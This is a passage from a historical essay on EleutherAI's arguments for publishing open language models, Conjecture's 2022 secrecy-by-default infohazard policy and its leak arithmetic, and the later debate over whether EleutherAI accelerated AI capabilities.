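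The retrospectives are limited as evidence. Leahy, Gao, Biderman and Eric Hallahan wrote the first one, so its statement of purpose comes from people near the centre of the project, who by then had a reputation to protect. They chose which messages to reprint, and they were trying to be funny. People who had drifted away from the project or disapproved of it do not appear.

The second retrospective is more convincing on this point because in it EleutherAI admits a weakness. In 2022 many of the alignment researchers, including Gao, left for jobs at Conjecture and OpenAI. Reading groups and discussions continued, but apart from interpretability the group was "not in a good position to do alignment research".

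## 2021 to 2022: the reasons for releasing models and the limits set on release

When EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, some people worried that others would misuse its models. The group responded in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which Leahy wrote, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*. EleutherAI conceded in the post that release was "always a tradeoff" but was "quite certain" that building and publishing a model like GPT-3 would be good for society.

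The post ends with a reminder that it does not cover everything members believed. But *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the group's largest model, repeated much of the post's argument, and its co-authors included Leahy, Gao and Purohit. People who later disagreed about open models had put their names to the same argument for publishing one. That argument had five parts, and someone could accept some and reject others.

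### Some safety research needs the weights

Like Gao, EleutherAI thought the first AI to transform the world might be a scaled-up language model, and that researchers could start studying such models early. They would need large models because some abilities barely show in small ones. For instance, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its input much better than smaller models could.

They would also need the weights. Leahy gave one reason in 2021 on a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 033*). A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the output, and keep adjusting them until the model does a task better. The numbers that work best often don't match any real token, so nobody could type them into an API.

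Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs far less. Leahy called this an arbitrage opportunity because one group could pay for the training once, and researchers who could not afford it could then use the model.

This is a good argument for giving researchers the weights, but it doesn't show that everyone else should have them. Grover's developers had at first sent their largest model only to researchers who asked. EleutherAI wanted to reach people with little money, and an application process might well have excluded those with no university affiliation. Publishing the weights didn't reach all of these people either, because, as Black and colleagues acknowledged, running GPT-NeoX-20B took one or two high-end graphics cards and fine-tuning it took much more.

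Some alignment researchers doubted that the larger models were necessary. Leahy recalled in 2022 that they had told him to use GPT-2 and challenged him to name three experiments that needed something bigger. He said he could have named three, but that this missed the point, because he had learned most from building large models and studying them closely. EleutherAI, which Leahy has since left, still wants to ensure that the study of such models is not restricted to a handful of companies.

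### Models of GPT-3's size are not world-ending

The evidence for this was that GPT-3 had existed for about a year and no malicious AGI had taken over. EleutherAI's models were much smaller, so the evidence applied even more strongly to them.

But GPT-3 had been available only through an API that year, so outsiders had not been able to retrain it in private. A model can also do a lot of harm without ending the world, so EleutherAI needed separate arguments about misuse.

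The reasoning also works only for developers behind the frontier. EleutherAI could treat GPT-3's size as safe because OpenAI had already built a model that big and nothing terrible had happened.

### The GPT-3 paper had already done most of the damage

EleutherAI said that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it. The paper showed that a simple design worked if a developer spent enough on it. As people say of the atomic bomb, "the only secret was that it was possible". EleutherAI added that OpenAI itself expected to stay only about six months ahead of anyone who tried to copy its work.

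The 99 per cent figure was not calculated, but there is some evidence about the lead. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* puts the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. The first equally good model that it counts as open, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. So six months was about right for a rich laboratory, but people who could not train their own model waited nearly two years. Anyone who published a comparable model sooner would have given those people earlier access to one.

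Some of EleutherAI's other evidence was weaker. Two of its six examples of similar projects, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were about a tenth of GPT-3's size or less and older than the GPT-3 paper, so they show that other companies were scaling up before the paper could have taught them to. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers using donated computing power could build such a model, "just about anyone can", but its volunteers never built one as large as GPT-3. In a 2022 interview on the Open Source Initiative's podcast (*Episode 3*), Leahy guessed that only a few hundred people had hands-on experience of building large models, and compared the work to alchemy.

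Suppose the claim is true anyway. Let D be the total harm that a type of model will do, s the share of it that will happen whether or not one more group publishes, and B the benefit of publishing. Publishing is worthwhile if:

B > (1 − s) × D

If s is 0.99, the benefit B has to outweigh only 1 per cent of the harm D. But if B is zero, publishing never has a net benefit under the formula, however large s is. On its own, then, the claim about the GPT-3 paper is a reason not to bother hiding a model, and the reason to publish one has to come from the research it makes possible. The size of D also matters, because even 1 per cent of a catastrophe is a large harm, unlike 1 per cent of the harm from spam.

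According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, participants thought the leading developers might have six to nine months before others reproduced their results. They concluded that these developers should hurry to set norms while few groups had large language models. Shlegeris had made a similar argument to Leahy in 2019.

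If the first announcement does nearly all the damage, whoever discovers something new has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Leahy said on The Jim Rutt Show that the most dangerous thing OpenAI had done was to tell the world that scaling worked. His argument for publishing a copy of GPT-3 was therefore also an argument against publishing the next discovery of that kind, including any by EleutherAI's own volunteers.

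### Nobody can keep the worst actors out

EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors to do more than 99 per cent of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Black and colleagues identified these actors as the companies and governments that could afford to train large models, which they considered far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. Leahy gave the example of Russian disinformation, telling the Open Source Initiative that if a few hackers could build these models, the Russian government could buy a supercomputer and do the same.

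This argument works only if the most dangerous actors are rich enough to train their own models. If the worst ten of 1,000 dangerous actors do 99 per cent of the harm in equal shares, and all ten can train their own models, withholding a model prevents at most 1 per cent of the harm. If just one of the ten can't, withholding it could prevent about a tenth. It is plausible that the worst actors are mostly states for propaganda, but much less plausible for a model that could help one person make a weapon.

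Black and colleagues also accused their opponents of inconsistency, pointing out that people who argued against release wanted others to go without large models but were not offering to give them up themselves. That is a fair complaint about companies that profit from the arrangement, but someone could consistently believe that a dangerous tool is safer with a few careful owners than with thousands of unknown ones.

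This argument addresses only misuse, but Leahy said in the same interview that he was "far more concerned" about accidents, in which well-meaning people build a system that does something they never intended and notice too late. The risk of an accident depends on how many people can run the risky experiment and how careful they are, much more than on their motives. The unilateralist's curse describes this situation, and giving models to more people makes it worse.

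### Hiding models does not protect public debate

OpenAI originally worried that GPT-2 could be used for fake news and spam. Drawing on Leahy's earlier essays, EleutherAI replied that language models were only the latest tool for attacking what people believe. It called them a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with doctored photographs by banning Photoshop. In its view, companies that sold access to a model through an API could claim to have made the public safer at almost no cost, while troll farms and social media algorithms kept doing worse damage.

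Gao and colleagues thought that mass-produced junk text was a problem with how the internet distributes content, and that solving it directly would take sweeping changes, such as much wider use of systems that verify who is speaking.

Changes like that take years, which is a reason to delay a model's release but also a reason not to rely on delay. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 to gain time, not as a permanent defence. EleutherAI was right that withholding a model does not repair public debate, but a delay of a few months can still be useful if someone uses the time to prepare.

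### What EleutherAI would not release

According to the same post, EleutherAI would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", with perhaps a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. A model that size would be about 5,700 times as large as GPT-3. The limit had no practical effect at the time, since EleutherAI could not build even a full-sized GPT-3.

Black and colleagues made a practical, limited case for publishing GPT-NeoX-20B, writing that it "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They argued that the organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had better models, so publication would mainly help people with less money. Black and colleagues urged anyone else with a powerful model to think about what to release, how and when.

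Leahy described a stricter limit in 2022, when someone asked him how Conjecture's secrecy fitted with his past. He replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, and that it would not publish a model that surpassed the state of the art. He must have been including closed models in the state of the art, because a limit based only on public ones would have ruled out every language model the group had released.

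He made the same point to the Open Source Initiative with a comparison to electricity. People once argued about whether it was too dangerous to have at home, and he was glad that the optimists won. He thought the optimists also had the better case on current language models. But nuclear weapons use electricity too, he said, and they are "a whole different class of thing". He strongly disagreed with some groups loosely connected with EleutherAI that believed in publishing everything.

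EleutherAI also kept some findings secret, according to Leahy, who said in 2022 that its members had been the first to make at least two discoveries that would make models more capable. One, which the group later published, was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning step by step. This account rests on Leahy's word. If it is right, the secrecy was a more serious act of restraint than the promise about a quadrillion parameters, because the members gave up credit for discoveries they had actually made.

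He did not think the group had made a mistake by releasing GPT-J, but he acknowledged that it might have.

### A threshold nobody defined

EleutherAI's position was therefore to publish models like these but stop before they became dangerous, though nobody said how to recognise that point. According to the 2021 post, it was "very unclear if and when" language models would develop far more dangerous abilities. A year later, Leahy was sure that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, but he did not know who would build it or what it would look like.

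A model's size was not enough to decide whether to release it, since Leahy's replication of GPT-2 had shown that models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability. EleutherAI did not name a test that a model would have to pass before release, or an ability that would rule out releasing it.

The limits it did state can also conflict over time. A rule against publishing anything beyond the state of the art loosens whenever a company builds a stronger model, but a rule against publishing anything truly dangerous does not. Both rules allowed GPT-J in 2021. If a company later built a system that could help someone cause mass death and offered it only through an API, the first rule would let a volunteer group publish a slightly weaker copy, while the second might forbid it.

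Two people could accept everything in the post and still disagree about whether to keep publishing as models grew. One might go on publishing because they thought dangerous systems were decades away and there would be plenty of warning. The other might stop early because they expected such systems within five years and feared a sudden jump in ability, as in Gao's strong scenario. Both could cite EleutherAI's observation that some abilities emerge only in larger models, since it is a reason to get large models to researchers soon and also a reason not to assume that the next model will be as harmless as the last.

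They could also disagree about whether anyone can stop the richest developers. Much of the case for release assumes that nobody can. Leahy still agreed in 2022, when he told the Open Source Initiative that asking people not to build AI was "hopeless". If governments could stop these developers, most of the harm from future models would be avoidable, and a group that published the weights of such a model could be responsible for far more than the last 1 per cent of that harm.

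## 2022: Conjecture adopts secrecy by default

In 2022 Leahy thought it was hopeless to ask the richest companies not to build advanced AI, but he could still try not to help them. He, Black and Alfour announced Conjecture that April, two months after EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B. The company would keep its models and findings private unless it decided to publish them.

### Why they founded a company

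The idea of starting a company came up early in EleutherAI's history, but Leahy set it aside to focus on open source. He told an interviewer in July 2022 that he returned to it in autumn 2021 because his research at EleutherAI was making no progress. Volunteers stuck at home during the pandemic had been more willing to fix bugs and collect data, but once they had jobs and social lives again, few wanted to spend their evenings on dull work. Around then, Nat Friedman, the chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, offered to help EleutherAI and gave it money. He met Leahy for coffee in Germany and asked whether he had ever thought of starting a company.

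Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gave the same reason more formally. It stated that alignment needed coordinated organisations, and that this was a major reason for founding Conjecture "rather than just supplying EleutherAI with more compute". More compute would have let the volunteers train larger models, but nobody could have ordered them to do boring tasks or keep secrets.

Conjecture started work in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. The day after the public announcement in April, adamShimi (2022) invited questions on LessWrong in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, and Leahy answered most of them. He said the founders had wanted an eight-figure investment quickly. Charitable funders at the time mostly gave smaller grants, with more conditions, and were wary of unproven teams. Venture investors asked for less, and Leahy thought they offered the best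 way to "scale to a billion dollars as fast as possible" while the founders kept control. Within five years, he wanted to be able to use a sum like that to run many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment.

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022. The investors included the Collison brothers, Karpathy, Friedman and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and told investors they never meant to give up control.

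Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked Leahy whether profitable products would make companies race harder to build powerful AI. Leahy replied that existing models could support far more products than anyone had built, so Conjecture could make money without competing to build the most capable model. Another reader noted that Conjecture's website called it an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how it would convince rivals that it was not racing them. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. He admitted that he knew of no reliable way to prove the company's intentions other than to state them and act accordingly.

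### Leahy's reasons for withholding research

Several readers asked why the founders of an open-source group would keep their research private. Leahy said EleutherAI would carry on as before, but he called Conjecture's approach "a bit of change" and gave three explanations for it.

Leahy's first point was that nobody can recall information once it has spread. If researchers publish by default, someone has to notice a danger in time to stop them, whereas a slow decision does no irreversible damage if they withhold by default. Leahy wanted to avoid what he called "retroactive damage control". *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how several fields handle dangerous research, makes the same point. A laboratory that withholds a finding can still publish it later, so there is some reason to wait when the consequences are very uncertain.

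But delaying publication can also make safety research less useful. Leahy said Conjecture took seriously the possibility that AGI was five years away. If it was, a useful safety result kept private for one year would miss a fifth of the time in which it could help anyone. The permanence of publication is therefore a better argument for checking research before release than for keeping it secret for long. Leahy seems to have had mainly checking in mind. He compared the policy to wearing a seat belt and expected Conjecture to publish most, perhaps nearly all, of its interpretability work.

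He also thought an open community was poorly suited to handling dangerous findings, because its ability to contain information was obviously limited.

Leahy's remaining reason for secrecy was that alignment research tends to make models more capable. Models are often less useful than they could be because they don't do what their users want, so fixing this advances alignment and also makes a better product. He imagined someone changing a network to make it easier to understand and finding that it had become five times as efficient. He considered it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on aligning current kinds of models would turn up ideas like this.

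Leahy wanted to make it easy for staff to ask for secrecy. He had heard second-hand that DeepMind's safety researchers wanted to hold back the company's paper on Chinchilla, a model that outperformed larger ones because DeepMind had trained it on more data, and that colleagues who worked on capabilities had pushed back. He wanted to prevent that problem at Conjecture, and said researchers there should lose "zero social capital" for raising such a concern.

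### What counted as a hazard

Conjecture published its internal rules on 29 July 2022, after taking comments from outsiders including Gao and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The company wanted others to hold it to the rules and perhaps adopt similar ones. It also thought organisations with matching rules could speak to each other more freely.

"Infohazard" can mean information that harms whoever hears it. Conjecture used the word for information that would bring AGI sooner by making careless developers more capable. Its examples were:

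- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique that does so
- a new theory that leads to such a technique
- the fact that Conjecture had used a particular published technique to train networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture was interested in using one

The last two concern techniques that anyone could already read about. Conjecture wanted to hide its interest in them because researchers publish far more ideas than anyone can try, and competitors could learn which ones were promising by watching what a capable team chose. EleutherAI had made a similar argument about the GPT-3 paper.

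The definition was also limited to hazards related to AGI capabilities, so it excluded, for instance, a finding that would help someone use an existing model to write propaganda. Conjecture was trying to slow the development of systems that people might lose control of, whereas the public argument over GPT-2 and GPT-3 had mostly been about misuse.

One reader of the policy complained that it explained how to handle a hazard but not how to recognise one. Apart from the five examples, the project leaders and Leahy decided what counted as a hazard. EleutherAI's own limits on release had the same gap. Conjecture presumed danger in doubtful cases, so any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable began as a secret.

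### Secret, private and public projects

Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who could know about it | How it moved to a more open level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every member of the project and the coordinator had to agree |
| Private | Groups named in a document, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every member had to agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve |
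| Public | Anyone | Already fully open, and Conjecture assumed this was permanent |

When someone proposed a project, its leader met Leahy, the "appointed infohazard coordinator". They discussed what the work covered, what people had already written down, and who knew or needed to know about it, then chose a level of secrecy. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

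For a secret or private project, the team wrote an access document listing who knew about the project and any facts they could share more widely. To add someone to a secret, a member spoke to the project leader and then gave the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy decided if anyone objected, and he could veto the addition even if nobody did.

Conjecture grouped its secrets by project because people find it hard to remember which of a hundred separate ideas they may mention. This meant hiding some harmless information along with dangerous information. Staff had to discuss secret and private projects aloud and keep details out of messages and documents where possible. Leahy and Black had founded EleutherAI, but they could not discuss their secret projects in its server's public channels, which the rules classed as a public outlet.

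These rules worked against Conjecture's own aim of being a coordinated organisation. Conjecture acknowledged that people have to share information to coordinate, avoid duplicating work and improve their ideas. It said that 99 per cent of research ideas are "not solutions, they are brain food", and that their whole value lies in being shared. It also admitted that writing things down helps people work together. Its rules gave up some of these benefits to reduce leaks.

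### The arithmetic of a secret

Conjecture justified the access lists with a short calculation. Suppose each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability q, and each person's success is independent of everyone else's. The chance that all n people do so is:

P = qⁿ

Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The table adds the result for a list of five.

| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | All 5 people keep them | All 30 people keep them |
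|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

If 30 people know a secret and each is 95 per cent likely to keep it, someone will probably talk. With five people, the chance of a leak is lower but still almost one in four.

Dividing people into small groups does not make a leak less likely, but it does limit what each leak reveals. If six secret projects each have five members of their own, not counting Leahy, there are still 30 people who might slip, and the chance that nothing gets out is still 0.21. Assuming that anyone who slips reveals everything they know, Conjecture would lose an average of 4.7 of the six secrets if all 30 people knew about every project, and about 1.4 if each person knew about only one.

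The assumption of independence is doubtful because colleagues share the same training, software and morale. If one cause, such as a folder accidentally made public, leads to several lapses, the chance that nobody slips is higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all 30 people succeed or fail together, that chance is 0.95. Although telling more people never makes a secret safer, the figures probably exaggerate the danger of telling everyone.

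Conjecture also did not measure how reliable its staff were, and the true value of q depends partly on how people feel. The company warned that secret work could take "an emotional toll", especially since many of its employees were young immigrants whose social lives centred on their colleagues. Someone who felt isolated would be more likely to talk. Conjecture suggested that employees have some projects they could discuss, or tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret without the technical details. It also said it should generally avoid employing people who found secrets hard to keep.

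### One person who could see everything

Leahy had to be on every access list because Conjecture wanted one person to set consistent standards, answer questions and know what the whole company was working on. Alfour, Black and Shimi, in that order, were next in line for the role.

This made Leahy unusually powerful, even for a chief executive. Ideally, people outside a secret project would not know how many such projects the company had. Critics pointed out in 2023 that employees might therefore be unable to judge the company's strategy or tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous. An engineer might know that one experiment was harmless without knowing how colleagues would combine it with others.

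Under the rules, Leahy could not release a secret unless everyone working on it agreed, and he could share only those facts about a project that its members had agreed to share. But he and the members could start and continue a secret project without consulting anyone else. The rules required outside review only before publication, so the outside experts might never hear of the riskiest work, which the company did not intend to publish.

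One reader also raised a practical objection, predicting that Leahy would become a bottleneck because researchers who needed a colleague's help would have to wait for a busy chief executive to approve it. The reader suggested that anyone in his position commit to answering very quickly.

Wasil and colleagues instead recommended that a review board, with members from the safety and security teams, assess catastrophic risks before a laboratory publishes anything. A board makes it harder for one person to hide a mistake, but it also means more people have to know each secret. If each person is 95 per cent likely to keep a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.95 with a single coordinator and 0.77 with a board of five. For a company that was afraid of speeding up AI by accident, having four more people who could notice a mistake might have been worth the added risk of a leak.

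### How outsiders could judge the research

Every member of a private project had to agree before it could be made public. One reader of the policy noticed that secret projects similarly became harder to open up as more people learned about them. The probabilities multiply, as they do for leaks. If each member would approve a release with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a group of five would agree unanimously 77 per cent of the time, and a group of 30 only 21 per cent of the time. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most cautious person decides for the group.

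The trusted outsiders also had to approve by a strong majority. Conjecture said it was considering Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but was still waiting for people to confirm. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version kept on its website, still required outside approval but no longer included these names. Reviewers may have served privately, but people outside the company could not ask them how the process had worked without knowing who they were.

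Outsiders had already run into this problem in April. Charlie Steiner asked whether tools for understanding current models would also work on more general systems. Leahy said he expected they would, but that explaining why might be an infohazard, so he would first put the explanation through an internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had decided and got no reply in the thread. Readers could not tell whether Leahy had a dangerous insight, a weak argument, or no time to answer.

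Conjecture's researchers still published some of their work under the policy of secrecy by default. When the founders visited California, Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, advised them to "publish your ideas so I and others can evaluate them". He later said he was glad they had done a good deal of this. LessWrong's list of posts connected with the company, *Conjecture (org)*, includes about 20 by its researchers from between April and late November 2022, and about ten more from the rest of the year. One of the later posts was an early report on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the many concepts that a network stores in overlapping form.

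But a long list of publications doesn't show what Conjecture withheld, which might have been one important discovery, a hundred trivial ones, or nothing. The problem became more serious in 2023, when the company gave few details of its new research plan, cognitive emulation, and critics objected that they could not tell whether it was feasible. Secrecy also hides the best evidence for it, since the public would not see a dangerous leak that the policy had prevented. Wasil and colleagues suggested that laboratories store unpublished findings in private archives with a date for each, which could at least let a company show later what it had held back.

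### Dismissal, and who could change the rules

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign agreements not to disclose its secrets. The company would immediately dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, whatever their rank. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate and had to explain his decision to the others who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide, and the company might ask outsiders to help.

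Conjecture expected some accidental leaks and asked people to report them quickly, promising to be especially lenient in the first few months. It gave examples of likely situations, such as an employee hearing someone at a coffee break describe an idea close to a secret project. The employee could listen, but could not share anything in return without going through the approval process, even if they might never meet that person again. The company also warned against boasting to romantic partners.

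These rules bound the staff much more tightly than they bound the founders. The policy was an internal document that Conjecture's leaders could rewrite, and the company planned to review it every three months. In 2023, critics doubted that the policy would survive commercial pressure, partly because Leahy had changed his mind about openness before. They proposed that the founders agree in advance to transfer voting control to an independent board in certain circumstances, such as if the company's value passed a set threshold.

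Some flexibility was necessary, because an unchangeable rule might have kept a safety discovery from other laboratories that urgently needed it. But the founders' freedom to change the rules was also a weakness, because anything they later decided to publish would be hard to take back. Conjecture relied mainly on shame to make itself follow the rules. It had published them so that people would notice if it broke them, though outsiders could check only the conduct they could see.

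### Whether other organisations followed

In November 2022 Conjecture reviewed its progress in *a retrospective after 8 months of work*. Many people had praised the infohazard policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Companies were still releasing more capable models "with no signs of slowing down".

Other organisations also limited what they published, though they did not copy Conjecture's system. MIRI had already announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Wasil and colleagues reported that Anthropic rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

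A closer match to Conjecture's policy came from people who had worked there. Lee Sharkey and a researcher who posts as beren were on the team behind Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. The team announced it on LessWrong in May 2023 (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing Apollo Research*). Two months later, Apollo Research (2023) published its own rules, which used the same three levels of secret, private and public. These were stricter in one way, because every new project started as secret, whether or not it seemed likely to make AI more capable. Apollo's director normally chose the level after consulting whoever had proposed the project.

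This default has lasted at Apollo Research, whose *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that new projects still begin at the highest level of secrecy and that staff have to justify any move to a lower one. But Apollo had a commercial reason for secrecy that Conjecture lacked, since AI companies would not let outsiders examine unreleased models unless they trusted them with trade secrets. Apollo's example shows that a research organisation can work under such rules for years, but it is weaker evidence that others came to share Leahy's fear of speeding up AI.

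### Conjecture's verdict on its first eight months

In the retrospective, Conjecture wrote that most of its research efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Its interpretability team had spent months on a new way of describing what happens inside a network, using geometric regions called polytopes instead of single neurons. The company judged that this work had so far had negligible practical value. An incubator for independent researchers had taught its five participants a lot about alignment but had not produced the radically new approaches that Conjecture wanted.

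The founders thought this happened because they had polished their work too much, not because of secrecy. They had done so partly to impress charitable funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They decided to publish sooner, even if some of the results were "imperfect, sometimes even stupid", so that other people could correct them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly agreed in a comment on the version that Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He thought the field was full of small findings that a researcher could make in a day but that nobody had written up. Conjecture would still keep infohazards secret, but was otherwise moving back towards the quick, unfinished exchanges that EleutherAI's members had valued.

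Conjecture was also short of money. Senior staff had spent much of their time seeking charitable funding, with disappointing results, and FTX had collapsed that month. Conjecture now wished it had started making products and approaching venture investors earlier. It set up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to test product ideas, and repeated that it would not build models beyond the state of the art to support its products.

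Pace thought that selling products might be "the beginning of the end" for the company. He worried that it would add to the excitement about AI and show others how profitable machine learning could be. Under its infohazard policy, Conjecture would not let outsiders learn that it was even interested in a published training technique, because the news might attract imitators, yet a successful product would attract them too.

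When the founders started Conjecture, they doubted that anyone could get AI developers to coordinate, and they concentrated on technical research. Eight months later, they had found other alignment labs more willing to cooperate than they expected, and had met many machine-learning researchers who had never heard a strong technical argument for taking alignment seriously. Conjecture began working directly to persuade people outside the company.

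## 2022 to 2023: the dispute over whether EleutherAI made AI safer or sped it up

As Conjecture set out to persuade outsiders, people who shared its fears were arguing about two of its founders' earlier work at EleutherAI, which had published a huge data set, several models and the code to train them. Some thought these releases had brought dangerous systems closer. Others thought EleutherAI had probably done more good than harm because it had drawn so many machine-learning researchers to alignment.

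### Leahy's defence in July 2022

In July 2022 the podcast host Michaël Trazzi interviewed Leahy for about three hours, beginning with a long series of questions about EleutherAI's impact. Leahy thought that people who blamed EleutherAI for spreading the idea of scaling were judging with hindsight. Researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the idea very quickly, he said, and only the alignment community had missed it. He may be right about the leading laboratories, but his argument leaves out the smaller companies, investors and hobbyists who learned about large models partly through EleutherAI.

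Most of the benefits Leahy claimed came from EleutherAI's influence on people. He said EleutherAI had deliberately created a place that respected machine-learning researchers and gave alignment high status, so that alignment was no longer "some weird thing some people in Berkeley think about". Of the five core members who changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four had gone into alignment. He also knew several professors who had come to talk about scaling and ended up taking alignment seriously.

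The figure of four out of five leaves out everyone who stayed in an ordinary machine-learning job. It also doesn't show that EleutherAI caused the four moves, since some members were worried before they joined. Shlegeris had argued for caution to Leahy a year before the group formed.

Leahy now had better evidence that the models were useful. David Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J to study how models store facts, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had studied GPT-Neo models. But he no longer sounded "quite certain", as EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* had put it, and he said it was not unreasonable to think the group should have withheld GPT-J.

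### Trazzi's estimate

One LessWrong reader responded to the interview by speculating about Leahy's motives. The reader wrote that an ambitious person who wanted status might have started a famous open-source group and then a venture-backed company, and found an altruistic reason for each. The reader then withdrew the comment as unfair to someone who was trying to do good. Minutes later, Trazzi replied that speculating about motives would not help anyone align AI, and that estimating what EleutherAI had done would be more useful.

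He scored each effect relative to the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which he set at −1. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting more researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Future models that people might publish using EleutherAI's infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
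| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in current kinds of models | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two groups could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Total, adding each column | −1 | 3.275 |

Trazzi concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good", while admitting that probabilities don't work this way. The range from −1 to 3.275 is much too wide for an 80 per cent range. An 80 per cent range normally leaves a 10 per cent chance that the true value is below its low end, so if the eight effects are independent, the chance that all of them fall below their low ends is one in a hundred million.

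If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the midpoints still add up, but the uncertainties partly cancel. With h₁ to h₈ as half the width of each range, half the width of the total is:

h = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₈²)

This gives a midpoint of 1.14 and a range of about 0.3 to 2.0. Correcting the arithmetic makes EleutherAI look better, because the whole range is now positive.

But the errors are probably not independent. Trazzi had just spent hours talking to Leahy and to someone who worked on GPT-J, and if they had made him too generous about one effect, they might have done the same for the others. Adding the ends of the ranges is correct in the extreme case where all eight errors are perfectly correlated.

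The guesses themselves are a bigger problem than the way he combined them. Trazzi separately counted the value of the meeting place, the researchers who became interested in alignment, and the members who changed careers, although the meeting place was valuable largely because it had such effects. If the four benefits were half as large as he thought, the midpoint would fall from 1.14 to 0.09. He also left out EleutherAI's part in the rise of Stability AI, which became the main complaint against the group a year later.

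The list still shows where Trazzi's favourable verdict came from. By his midpoints, the Pile and GPT-J together did slightly more harm than good (−0.35), and all of the net benefit came from people becoming interested in alignment. EleutherAI had publicly defended release mainly by pointing to the research that open models would make possible.

A defender could reply that few of those people would have come without models to build. EleutherAI later wrote that many people joined the server to be near those doing cutting-edge research, and that activity fell in 2022 when its leaders went to work elsewhere. That is a good reason to train models in public, but the group could have done so without publishing the finished weights.

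Trazzi also took the harms more seriously than Leahy did. Leahy had said in the interview that 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, which would leave about 0.01 on Trazzi's scale for everything that followed. Trazzi thought the Pile alone had done at least ten times that much harm, because leading laboratories trained on it. There is some evidence that they did, as *GPT-NeoX-20B* reports that the developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model in GPT-3's class, confirmed training it on the Pile.

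Trazzi wrote that once the project was succeeding, EleutherAI's leaders could hardly delete the server or tell people who had worked for months that the group would not publish after all. He meant this as an excuse, but another reader, Ofer, thought it described a general way in which people could contribute to a catastrophe. Before EleutherAI knew what the model could do, it had promised CoreWeave that it would publish the weights.

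### The 2023 critique and Stability AI

In June 2023, two anonymous critics judged EleutherAI more harshly in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. One critic was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience. They mostly criticised Conjecture's research and Leahy's character, but they also argued that EleutherAI had "mostly failed at its goals of AI safety" and had made AI more capable instead.

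Their main example was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It had raised $100 million and called itself an AGI laboratory. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's Discord server and, as the critics understood it, had recruited much of his first team there. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and a language model, StableLM, in April 2023. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with Stability working on capabilities and Conjecture on alignment.

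EleutherAI confirms much of this in its second retrospective. It says Stability "scooped up" most of the members experienced in making images from text, and that this research gradually moved off the server. But it also says Stability's support was critical to reviving EleutherAI in the second half of 2022, when the group turned to interpretability. Some of the company's money therefore paid for the kind of research the critics wanted.

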